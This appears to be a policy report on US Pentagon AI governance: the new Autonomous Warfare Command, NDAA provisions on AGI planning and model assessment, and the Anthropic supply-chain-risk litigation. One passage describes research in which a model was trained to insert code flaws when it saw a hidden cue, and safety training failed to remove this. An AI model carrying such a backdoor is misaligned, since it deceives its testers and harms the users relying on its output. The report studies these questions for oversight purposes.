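Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military command for drones and robots, on 30 September 2026 in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It is to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

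A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command under Owen West, director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. In their memo of 30 November, as Vincent reported, they set these dates:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance on the new command to the joint force, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress about the powers the command would need.
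- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can start work.

No public report confirms that the team met the 4 December deadline, though it may have sent the guidance privately.

The command has no publicly known assignment to write doctrine. Hegseth said in his speech that autonomous systems have "enormous implications" for doctrine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The mission statement in the November memo concerns building and sustaining affordable unmanned forces, and none of the reported deadlines involves publishing doctrine.

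Congress could change that. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command and Cyber Command already have such powers, and Congress made their heads responsible for developing doctrine for their own kinds of operations. If it did the same here, the new commander would be legally required to write doctrine for autonomous warfare. If Congress does nothing, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", and those might include work on doctrine.

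Doctrine from this command would probably cover how to use, supply and defend against large numbers of cheap drones. It could affect an AGI-class system that directed a drone swarm, but probably not one that advised a general on when to end a war. Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, a study of the future of warfare directed by Elon Musk, the drone-maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. The study may take up such questions, but it has no power to issue doctrine. Congress has asked the committee created by the 2025 law to analyze how AGI would affect doctrine.

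## The 2025 law that orders the Pentagon to plan for AGI

Section 1535 of the FY26 NDAA orders the secretary of defense to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officers and officials, to prepare for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must write a policy and a strategy for very capable AI. But Congress did not require the department to adopt either, and there is no public sign that the committee has met.

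### What the committee must produce

As enacted, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives the committee six tasks. The table pairs each task with a question it raises about the AGI-class system from the earlier example, which proposes 900 targets for a six-week air campaign.

| Task | What the committee must do | A question about the campaign planner |
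|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decide how to evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than any existing ones, and how to reduce their risks | Who may approve the planner for use in a war? |
| Forecast | Analyse how AI models and related technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons | When will a planner this capable be available? |
| Operational effects | Analyse what advanced AI would change in technology, doctrine, training and resources | How should a staff check a plan that it could not have written? |
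| Strategy | Plan how to adopt and oversee advanced AI, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals | Who can overrule the planner? |
| Adversaries' direction | Assess where rivals' technology, operations and doctrine are heading, including any pursuit of AGI | Will the enemy have a planner too? |
| Threats | Analyse how adversaries might use advanced AI, and develop ways to counter it | How could U.S. forces defend against it? |

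Congress was most specific about the strategy. The committee must propose ethical, policy and technical guardrails that prevent misuse and maintain "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". It must also assess how commanders can keep control of their operations when they use AI, and how people could override a system. The phrase "to the extent practical" leaves room to conclude that some decisions happen too fast for a person to make. Directive 3000.09's rule on human judgment has no such qualification.

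It is harder to tell which systems the policy should cover. Congress asked for a policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones but gave no date for the comparison. Suppose a company releases a model in March 2027 that outperforms all earlier models. If "existing" means existing in December 2025, when the act became law, the policy covers the model. If it means existing when someone applies the policy, the policy stops covering the model on the day the Pentagon can first buy it. The first reading makes much more sense. The committee could also avoid the problem by putting its rules in the strategy, which covers "advanced or general purpose" AI and so includes models already in use.

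Congress did not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human cognitive ability "across any task". By that standard, the Pentagon could deny that a system was AGI if the system failed at a single task. The policy also covers systems that only approach AGI, so the missing definition does less harm than it otherwise would.

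### Members and powers

The committee has two chairs, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the deputy secretary of defense. The other members named in the act are:

- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, and of the National Guard Bureau
- the under secretaries for acquisition and sustainment, for research and engineering, and for intelligence and security
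- the comptroller, who runs the department's budget
- the chief digital and AI officer

The secretary can add representatives of the military departments, innovation centres and other parts of the department.

Congress left the under secretary for policy off the list, which is odd because the committee's first task is to write a policy. That official must approve every autonomous weapon that goes through the two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. Congress also did not name the department's general counsel, its head of operational testing or any of the commanders who would use an AGI-class system in a war, though the secretary could add all of these officials.

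The committee must meet at least once every three months. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, as Basumallik and colleagues pointed out, so its members have to use staff and money from their own offices.

Section 1535 does not require the secretary to sign the committee's policy or the services to follow it. The committee must analyse how advanced AI would affect doctrine, but it does not have to write any. The policy will not be binding unless one of the committee's co-chairs acts. The deputy secretary can issue it as a Pentagon directive, and the vice chairman can press for a joint publication.

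Section 1535 imposes a duty to plan and exempts no one from any rule about AI. Congress wrote it as a free-standing provision rather than an amendment to title 10 of the U.S. Code, and all its requirements end on 31 December 2027. If the required committee never met, a member of the public almost certainly could not enforce the duty in court. Only the congressional defence committees could do much about it.

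The deputy secretary is due to send those committees a report on the steering committee's findings by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Few of the other AI documents that the Pentagon must submit have to be made public. The notices of autonomous-weapon waivers under section 1061, for example, go only to Congress.

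### From the Senate bill to the enacted text

The idea came from Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" on 31 July 2025. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), has the same two chairs and almost the same members as the enacted law, and the same deadlines for creating the committee, reporting and shutting down.

Rounds's bill did define AGI, as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific jobs. That definition is close to this report's working definition of an AGI-class system, but it also includes systems that only have the potential to reach human level.

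The bill was mainly about adopting AGI. It called for an adoption strategy with ethical and policy guardrails, and listed ways to pay for it, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees. The enacted law drops the list of funding methods and the definition. It adds requirements for a policy on governance and risk and for regular meetings, and it mentions human override.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation traces the final version to section 1626 of the Senate's defence bill and section 235 of the House's. Congress replaced "artificial general intelligence" with "advanced" or "general purpose" AI in several places, so the Pentagon can't put off most of the work by arguing that AGI is far away or that nobody agrees on what it is.

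### Whether the committee has met

The secretary had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. In a letter on 3 March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing to Senate staff on his plans for the committee within 60 days, or by 2 May. The letter is in Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). There is no public record of the briefing, but staff briefings are often unannounced.

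Basumallik and colleagues at the Institute for Law and AI found no public evidence by 30 June that the committee had been set up or had held its first meeting. They did not think this was necessarily a cause for concern, since the law does not require the department to announce either event. As of early December, no such evidence has become public.

If Hegseth set up the committee by the April deadline, its members should have met at least three times by the end of 2026. If he has not, the report is still due in January, so they could hardly meet more than once or twice before then and would have only a few weeks to forecast the path to AGI.

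In his letter, Senator Banks suggested six areas for the committee to study, all connected with China. For instance, he asked how well the United States could detect an advanced AI system that China was developing in secret data centres, and whether power use, cooling or chip shipments would reveal it. He also asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to improve itself rapidly, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead.

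Banks's questions are reasonable, and Congress assigned the committee two tasks on adversaries. But he did not ask how American commanders would oversee or override their own systems. If his letter is the only pressure from Congress, the committee may spend most of its effort on China and treat the guardrails as an afterthought.

### The assessment framework in section 1533

For the AI that the Pentagon already uses, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team from across the department to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, which includes members from the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff.

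The framework must set performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. It must also specify what developers have to document, how long an assessment remains valid and when the department can rely on another agency's assessment. Separately, the team must write guidelines for models the department is considering buying and a process for approving particular uses. Congress let the team decide what the standards should be, so a framework could require 99% accuracy or only 60% and still satisfy the statute.

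The table shows how the deadlines in the two sections fit together.

| Date | Steering committee (section 1535) | Assessment team (section 1533) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | Secretary sets it up | |
| 1 June 2026 | | Secretary sets it up |
| 1 January 2027 | | Secretary names offices to lead on different uses of AI |
| 31 January 2027 | Report to Congress | |
| 1 June 2027 | | Team finishes the framework |
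| 31 December 2027 | Committee ends | |
| 1 January 2028 | | Department finishes assessing its major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | | Team ends, and another office takes over |

The committee planning for AGI will end one day before the assessments of the military's existing AI are due, so it will not have the full results unless the department finishes early.

The framework may also arrive too late to influence what the department buys. NSPM-11 required agencies to speed up their purchases of models by 3 October 2026, but the team has until June 2027 to finish its framework. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts.

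Congress asked for more briefings here than in section 1535. The secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each of the four steps, from setting up the team to assessing the systems. However, the 30 days start when the department completes a step, not when the step is due. If the department never finished the framework, it would not owe Congress a briefing on it, and legislators would have to notice the missed deadline themselves.

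The Pentagon renamed the chief digital and AI officer's organisation the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026 without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The officer still has to lead the assessment team.

### A very capable model with 40 users

The department has to assess only its "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must meet three conditions:

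1. It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the department categorises as high-impact, or whose compromise would have a serious adverse effect on the department or on individuals.
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or the department's other functions, including office work.

A system that the department uses only for research, development, testing or evaluation, and has not deployed for operations, does not count.

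Suppose 40 staff officers at a regional headquarters use the AGI-class campaign planner. It meets the first condition because it runs on the headquarters' main command network, and it clearly meets the third because it plans air campaigns. But it doesn't meet the second, which requires 500 users, so the department has no duty to assess it by January 2028 or later.

Now suppose that 6,000 clerks use a much simpler model to check travel claims, and that this model can change records in the department's pay system. A serious fault could stop people's wages, so the model probably meets all three conditions. The department would then have to assess it, even though it would not have to assess the model that proposes bombing targets.

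Sharing the planner more widely might not help. If ten headquarters each gave 40 officers access, the planner would still have only 400 users. Thousands of pilots and missile crews might carry out its plans, but receiving an order does not normally make someone a user of the software that helped write it. Congress did not define "user", so an official who wanted to include the planner could try a broader reading. But nobody could easily force a reluctant official to adopt that reading.

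The planner might share its underlying model with a chatbot that hundreds of thousands of people use, and the department might assess the chatbot. That would provide some evidence about the planner, such as whether the model invents facts. It would not show whether the planner chose sensible targets when connected to live intelligence, because nobody would have tested the chatbot for that.

A user threshold is a poor test of importance for an AGI-class system, though a fairly good one for ordinary office software, where a program that few people use can do only limited damage. An AGI-class system does work that used to need a large staff, so the more capable the planner became, the fewer officers the headquarters would need to run it, and the further its user count would fall below 500. Basumallik and colleagues made the related point that some of the most powerful systems may be available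 to only a few people.

Congress had a practical reason for the limit. The department is short of people with the skills to assess models, and without a threshold they could spend months on trivial tools. But Congress also told the team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use. A threshold based on those levels would have excluded the trivial tools and still covered the planner.

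The department can still choose to assess the planner. The framework must cover the models the department currently uses, however few users they have, and the team could recommend that high-risk systems go through it regardless of size. Section 1533 does not make clear how far the framework governs systems that are not major. Basumallik and colleagues suggested that Congress ask how the department plans to assess these systems and consider requiring standards for them in a later act.

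### AGI in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much more ambitious measure in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Representative John Moolenaar had proposed an initiative with similar duties in an August 2025 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

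Harrigan defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber attack, persuasion, self-improvement and work related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This expert standard is higher than the human level in the Rounds bill, and most of the examples are abilities that could make a system dangerous. The initiative would also define several tiers of AGI for the department, so that officials could prepare for one dangerous ability without waiting for a system that had them all.

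The initiative would have to:

- run war games on crises that AGI might cause, and write plans for responding to them, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing centres
- identify where the department lacks the legal powers or staff to carry out those plans
- find ways to stop adversaries from stealing the most dangerous systems, possibly borrowing from the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons
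- assess whether the department should build AGI itself, in a single highly secure project
- teach every general and admiral about AI, including the problems of keeping it safe and under control

Within a year, the chief digital and AI officer would also have to plan how to include the initiative's findings in the military's campaign and contingency plans. This would bring AGI closer to commanders' daily work than anything in section 1535 does, though it would still not be doctrine.

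The amendment would fix several weaknesses of the steering committee. It defines AGI, sets staff qualifications, creates a special hiring authority, and requires annual reports that explain each missed target. It also has no end date. But the work would fall to an office that, Oliverio reported, was already struggling to fill its responsible AI posts. Harrigan's amendment provides no money for more staff, so Congress would have to fund them separately.

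Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, was more concerned with the risks of the Pentagon's own AI. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the secretary to review "catastrophic and other significant risks" from the department's purchase, development and use of advanced AI, including the risks of different levels of autonomy. Section 1535 calls for a policy on reducing risk but does not include the word "catastrophic".

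Writing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The House Rules Committee limited debate in July to the amendments listed in its own report. Among those that the House adopted by voice vote, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, were two on AI governance:

- Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, proposed a strategy for spreading AI across the department and the defence industry. The strategy would have to identify barriers to adoption and needs for staff and infrastructure.
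- Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, wanted the department to publish an unclassified summary of each twice-yearly report on its policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, as far as practicable.

Carson's amendment is the more useful of the two for outsiders because it would let them follow changes to the policy without relying on leaks or on a committee's willingness to share.

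The House passed the whole bill 216 to 212, largely along party lines, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. Basumallik and colleagues found other AI provisions in the committee drafts, including ones on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department and on using AI agents at scale.

The House and Senate versions still differed on 8 December, Aviation Week reported. Harrigan and Foushee had both written their amendments for Title II, which covers research and testing. The Title II text that the House released that day contains neither the AGI Preparedness Initiative nor the review of catastrophic risks. Its only section with "artificial intelligence" in the heading creates a pilot programme on automated data security for AI systems. The two proposals have apparently failed in the form their sponsors wrote, though AGI provisions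 could still be in another title, since Congress often puts AI provisions outside Title II, as it did with section 1535.

### Whether the committee will change anything

Supporters of the committee can argue that it forces busy people to think about AGI. Pentagon programmes compete for money and leaders' attention, and a problem that may be years away usually loses. A statutory deadline gives someone on the deputy secretary's staff a reason to schedule work on AGI. Basumallik and colleagues noted that the department has used similar committees to prompt action on software and autonomous systems. ARI called the committee "high-level institutional infrastructure" and expected its findings to inform later policy.

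The choice of members supports this view. These officials control much of the department's research, buying and budgeting, so they could act on their own conclusions, while a paper by mid-level analysts could be ignored. If the officials agreed that no headquarters should use an AGI-class planner without an independent test, they could require one without waiting for Congress.

The members' seniority is also a reason for doubt, because they have many other duties. The vice chief of the Army will probably send a deputy, who may send a colonel. Basumallik and colleagues worried that more junior people would draft a report to satisfy Congress and leave the difficult disagreements for later. The statute makes that easy because it requires the deputy secretary to report on the committee's "findings", so a report that described the policy as still in progress would arguably comply.

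The Pentagon's recent record also supports the sceptics. The council that coordinates its work on responsible AI stopped meeting for months, even though it had a detailed plan to carry out. The steering committee has no such plan. Its members also serve under a secretary who has told the department to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, so they would need some courage to recommend a guardrail that slowed adoption.

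On this evidence, the committee seems more likely to produce a report than to change how the department handles AI. The report could still be useful, because the Pentagon has never published an account of how it would govern AGI-class systems, and even a cautious one would give Congress and the public something specific to criticise. How useful it is will depend on details such as whether it names the official who can stop a commander from using a system.

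The committee will have eleven months left after the report, with nothing more to deliver. It could use that time to turn its policy into a directive or to propose joint doctrine. Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress would have to push for this through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. Senator Banks has started with a letter, but it has received no public answer.

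## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

In February 2026 the Department of Defense told the AI company Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it as a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have ruled on the exclusion, one against the government and one for it. The dispute is the closest thing yet to a test of whether national security can override a company's own restrictions on its model. The government has kept Anthropic out of defence work, but it has not forced the company to supply Claude without the limits.

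### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, relies mostly on undisputed facts and describes a good working relationship between the Pentagon and Anthropic until early 2026. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users accessed a special version, Claude Gov, through other contractors' platforms.

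Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

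In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made similar language mandatory for AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions.

From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Under Secretary Emil Michael. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI made things possible that lawmakers had not considered when they wrote existing law. He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

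### What officials threatened and what they did

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

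Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company and that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

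| Measure | Threat or announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | Hegseth raised it on 24 February | No public record that he used it |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | Trump announced it on 27 February | Many agencies cut off Claude; a court blocked the ban on 26 March |
| Ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Hegseth announced it on 27 February | The same court blocked it; the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
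| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Hegseth threatened a designation on 24 February | He signed it on 3 March; the same court blocked it |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The same threat | He signed it on 3 March; it remains in force |
| "Major civil and criminal consequences" | Trump threatened them on 27 February if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out | No public record of any |

### The two supply-chain statutes

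Congress wrote both statutes to keep compromised technology out of government systems. A typical case would be a foreign supplier that hides malicious code in a network router. The statutes give the government powers over purchasing. Neither mentions AI or exempts the military from any AI rule.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence policy act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
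| What it protects | The military's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, more broadly |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
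| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency head can delay if the need is urgent |
| Who reviews it | A federal district court | Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

To use section 3252, the secretary first consults procurement officials. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The secretary then makes the two findings in writing and tells the congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. After that, the department can bar the company from contracts and subcontracts for the systems concerned.

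Section 4713 works similarly, except that the supplier should normally have a chance to respond before the agency head decides. An exclusion need not have an end date. In its petition for review, Anthropic (2026) quoted the department's notice as taking effect immediately and lasting until the secretary changes or ends it in writing.

Because the two statutes send challenges to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The table lists the main rulings.

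| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's contractor ban and the section 3252 designation until a final decision |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, but sped up the case |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 designation, 2–1 |

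### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The definition covers covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on a contract term.

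She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth did not discuss less intrusive measures in his letters to Congress.

The government had little evidence that Anthropic posed a danger. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. Judge Lin replied that the department tests each new version and decides when to deploy it.

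That reply may overstate what testing can catch. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to write safe code in most circumstances but insert flaws when it saw a particular cue, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A tester who did not know the cue could miss it. But the same is true of every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of its kind, so the only remaining difference was whether the department trusted the company.

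Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin noted that the department is free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges pressed Anthropic's lawyer on whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk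 Label* (2026).

Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed.

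Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the statute was aimed at hostile actors. The majority held that to manipulate something is merely to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the department dislikes would be a risk. Both passages appear in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

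The statute's text offers some support to each side. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general word in light of the words around it. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law supported a different reading.

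### How far the two rulings conflict

Both rulings can be right because the statutes differ. A company could fall outside section 3252 because it is not an adversary, yet still fall under section 4713.

The rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had argued for AI safeguards for years without suffering for it, and that Hegseth acted only when the company refused a contract term (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. She reasoned that the two limits had also been in place for years without trouble, and that the difference in February was that Anthropic took the argument to the public.

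Timing cannot show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, since Amodei's final refusal and his public statement were the same event. Michael's memo is better evidence. It cited both Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons the risk had grown. That suggests the government had both motives, so it matters how each court treats a mixed motive. Judge Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the public criticism. Katsas saw no causal link between the speech and the exclusion, so the question did not arise for him.

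The judges also disagreed about the facts. One of the refusals that the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation abroad, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Katsas could still say that the episode had left officials uncertain, but it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would interfere.

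The majority accepted that it was procedurally fair for Hegseth to act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards. Judge Lin found no emergency that justified acting first under section 3252. The department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases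 since 2018. As of early December, no decision on the petition is public.

The government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

The section 4713 designation is therefore the operative one for now. As Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, it lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. Contractors may use Claude for their other business, and civilian agencies may buy it but are not required to.

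It is less clear whether the department has ended the $200 million agreement. In August the government argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and no later public account settles the question.

The rest of the government has not refused to deal with Anthropic. In April, news reports cited in Judge Lin's order said that even the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

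### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its product to the military. Unlike an exclusion, which takes a product away from the military, this would have overridden the company's decision. Judge Lin noted that the threat contradicted Hegseth's declaration days later that Anthropic was a danger, because using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

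Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and perform them ahead of its other work. The Pentagon routinely does this by giving an order a priority rating. If a manufacturer has one jet engine ready and two buyers, the buyer with the rated order gets it. Wilful refusal is a crime that carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act protects a company that complies from liability to customers whose orders are delayed as a result. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he sets, a broader power that presidents have seldom used since the Cold War.

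What the act could have done to Anthropic depends on what the order demanded.

1. **Claude Gov on its existing terms, ahead of other customers.** The act fairly clearly allows this. It would have achieved nothing, because Anthropic was already willing to supply the model on those terms.
2. **The same model without the two limits.** This was the real dispute. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could say that its usage policy was such a term, since its military customers had always accepted the two limits. The government could say that the phrase means price and delivery, and that a supplier could otherwise defeat the act by writing restrictive terms. Compliance would have taken no engineering, because the limits existed only in the contract.
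3. **A new version trained to refuse less.** The government's case is weakest here. The same rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could also argue that forcing its staff to train different values into a model compels speech.

No court has decided whether the act allows the second or third kind of order for an AI model. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act in a milder way, relying on its information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a future secretary would need to check that they were in force.

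### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a secretary of defense, but neither can remove Amodei. If every supplier set its own rules of engagement, what a commander could do would depend on which model the headquarters had bought. Even a reasonable limit can cause trouble if it is vague. An officer might have to decide during an operation whether a partly automated air defense counts as "lethal autonomous warfare". Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions, but no commander would want to rely on that arrangement.

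*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects that Judge Lin's decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the department, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

That concession narrows the dispute, because if Anthropic may decline, the department could buy from someone else and its right to decide how it fights was never in danger. The department answers that Claude was built into other contractors' products, so ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have removed the model from military systems. That is a good reason for some power over subcontractors, but it does not explain Hegseth's attempt to stop those companies from using Claude in their civilian work, an attempt the government did not defend in court.

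Anthropic's best argument is that companies are free to turn down work, and that it is normal to refuse to sell a product for a use it cannot safely perform. Anthropic also knows its model's failures better than the department does, and the limits it asked the department to accept had applied from the start.

The argument about surveillance is different. Suppose the department buys phone-location records from a data broker. An analyst might use them to follow a few suspects, but a capable model could combine them with other purchased data to describe the daily lives of millions of Americans. Each purchase might be lawful because legislators assumed nobody had the staff for analysis on that scale. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit such analysis until Congress or a court prohibited it.

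The arguments for the two limits may therefore change in opposite directions as models improve. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous warfare as a judgment about today's models, so better test results should weaken it. The argument for the limit on surveillance gets stronger as models become more capable, and it would be strongest for an AGI-class system. But it is an argument for a new statute, because Anthropic has no special authority to fill the gap it can point out in the law.

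### The agreements with eight companies

The department found other suppliers, announcing agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Anthropic is very unlikely to have been one of them, because the section 4713 designation was in force.

The full contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare their usage terms. The agreements very probably contain an "all lawful uses" clause, since the department had just excluded a supplier for refusing one. The clause's effect would depend partly on whether it defines "lawful" by current statutes or by the law in force at the time of use, and on whether it mentions Pentagon policy.

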